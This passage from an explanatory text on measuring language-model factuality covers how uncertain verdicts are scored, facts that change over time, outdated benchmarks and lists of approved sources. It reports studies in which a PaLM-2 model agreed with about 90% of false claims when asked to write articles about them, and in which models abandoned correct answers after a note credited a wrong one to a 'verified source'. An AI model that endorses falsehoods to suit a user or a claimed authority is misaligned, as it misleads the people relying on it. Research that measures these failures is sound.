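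How a developer counts uncertain verdicts, such as LaMDA's "Not Sure", can decide which of two models looks better, as this invented example shows.

| | Cautious model | Outspoken model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with external claims | 100 | 100 |
| Supported | 72 | 60 |
| Unsupported | 18 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 30 |
| Groundedness if uncertain responses are dropped | 72/90 = 80% | 60/70 = 86% |
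| Groundedness if they count as failures | 72/100 = 72% | 60/100 = 60% |

Dropping uncertain responses from the score lets a model take sides in any dispute without a penalty, while counting them as failures teaches it to avoid controversial subjects. If the outspoken model accurately attributed the views in its 30 uncertain responses, those responses would count as supported, and it would score 90% under either rule. A developer can make the choice of rule visible by publishing all three shares.

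### Facts that change

The claim about Britain's female prime ministers, taken from *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), was true in 2019 and false in 2023. A verdict on such a claim means little without a reference time, so Niwa and colleagues attach one to every label.

It is natural to judge a chatbot's response by what was true when the user received it. Suppose a model correctly names a company's chief executive in June, she resigns in July, and a rater checks the response against the web in August. The rater would mark the response wrong. If the model had named her successor in June, the rater might mark a false response as correct.

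Automated tests have the same problem when their answer keys are out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that outdated answers in popular benchmarks cause evaluators to mark correct responses as wrong. It also reports that models' responses mostly agreed better with current facts than with the benchmarks' answers.

Tests of changing facts can also become too easy. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that, without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older test of changing facts, but only 20.5% of LiveNewsBench's questions about fresh news. The model could evidently answer much of FreshQA from memory. A high FreshQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find new information, and test developers have to keep writing new questions.

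Even when given the right pages, a model has to choose between old and new values. In Cattan and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded properly to 74.2% of questions where some pages were outdated or mistaken. A common error was hedging between several answers when the latest page settled the question. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a prompt that removes some of the ambiguity. The prompt states which year the model should answer for, defines "current" and "latest" by that year, and labels each document with its date when known.

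Verdicts tied to a date cost more because someone has to find out what was true on that date, and old pages disappear. They also become outdated as facts change. If 46% of JSFactCheckBench's 1,913 claims can change, the same share as its questions, rechecking those claims once at the original price of $7.50 each would cost about $6,600.

### Approved sources

A developer can avoid many poor pages by deciding in advance which publishers to trust. Bashlovkina and colleagues measure how closely a model agrees with such publishers, a property they call trusted source alignment. It applies to uncertain or controversial claims, whose truth may be impractical to establish directly. Trusted source alignment overlaps heavily with factual accuracy, but the two can differ because trusted publishers also make mistakes.

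Their test uses 20,871 claims reviewed by fact-checkers that had passed the International Fact-Checking Network's yearly assessment. About two-thirds of the claims have a clear verdict, 1,710 true and 12,515 false. The prompt gives the date and country of the review, asks "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and requires a yes or no. The score is

balanced accuracy = (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims rejected) ÷ 2

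A model that always answered "No" would be right on 88% of these claims, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The largest version of PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, accepted 83% of the true claims and rejected 77% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. The smallest version scored 51% because it rejected nearly every claim.

The score depends on how the user asks. When Bashlovkina and colleagues told a mid-sized PaLM-2 to write a short article about each claim, it agreed with about 90% of the false ones. It explained why cities such as Munich were capitals, although it could name the correct capitals. Alignment measured with a neutral question therefore does little to predict what the model will tell a user who already believes a falsehood.

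An approved list goes further and limits which pages can be used to check a claim, as JSFactCheckBench's does. The main objection is that it also excludes correct sources. A village newsletter may be the only publication to report that a footbridge has closed. In the early 1980s, the standard medical textbooks on such a list would have contradicted the correct claim that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Even low-quality news sites publish many true stories. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, participants made 2,782 judgements of true articles from such sites, compared with 2,275 judgements of false articles from all sites.

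Errors in a list are also harder to catch if the model defers to it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of the trivia answers they had previously got right.

Defenders of lists can reply that a missing source need not count against a claim. If no listed page mentions the footbridge, the verdict should be "not enough information", and a person can then check the newsletter. The developer can also add local publishers and vary the list by subject, since a council is a good authority on its bridges but not on ulcers. These measures answer the objection about local sources better than the one about minority views, because the textbooks would have contradicted the claim about bacteria. In that case, the response could have attributed the new theory to the researchers who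 proposed it.

The reply also depends on somebody checking the undecided claims further. A developer could research a random sample of them on the open web. If 30 out of 100 had good support there, the list would be too narrow, and the developer could see from those 30 which publishers to add.
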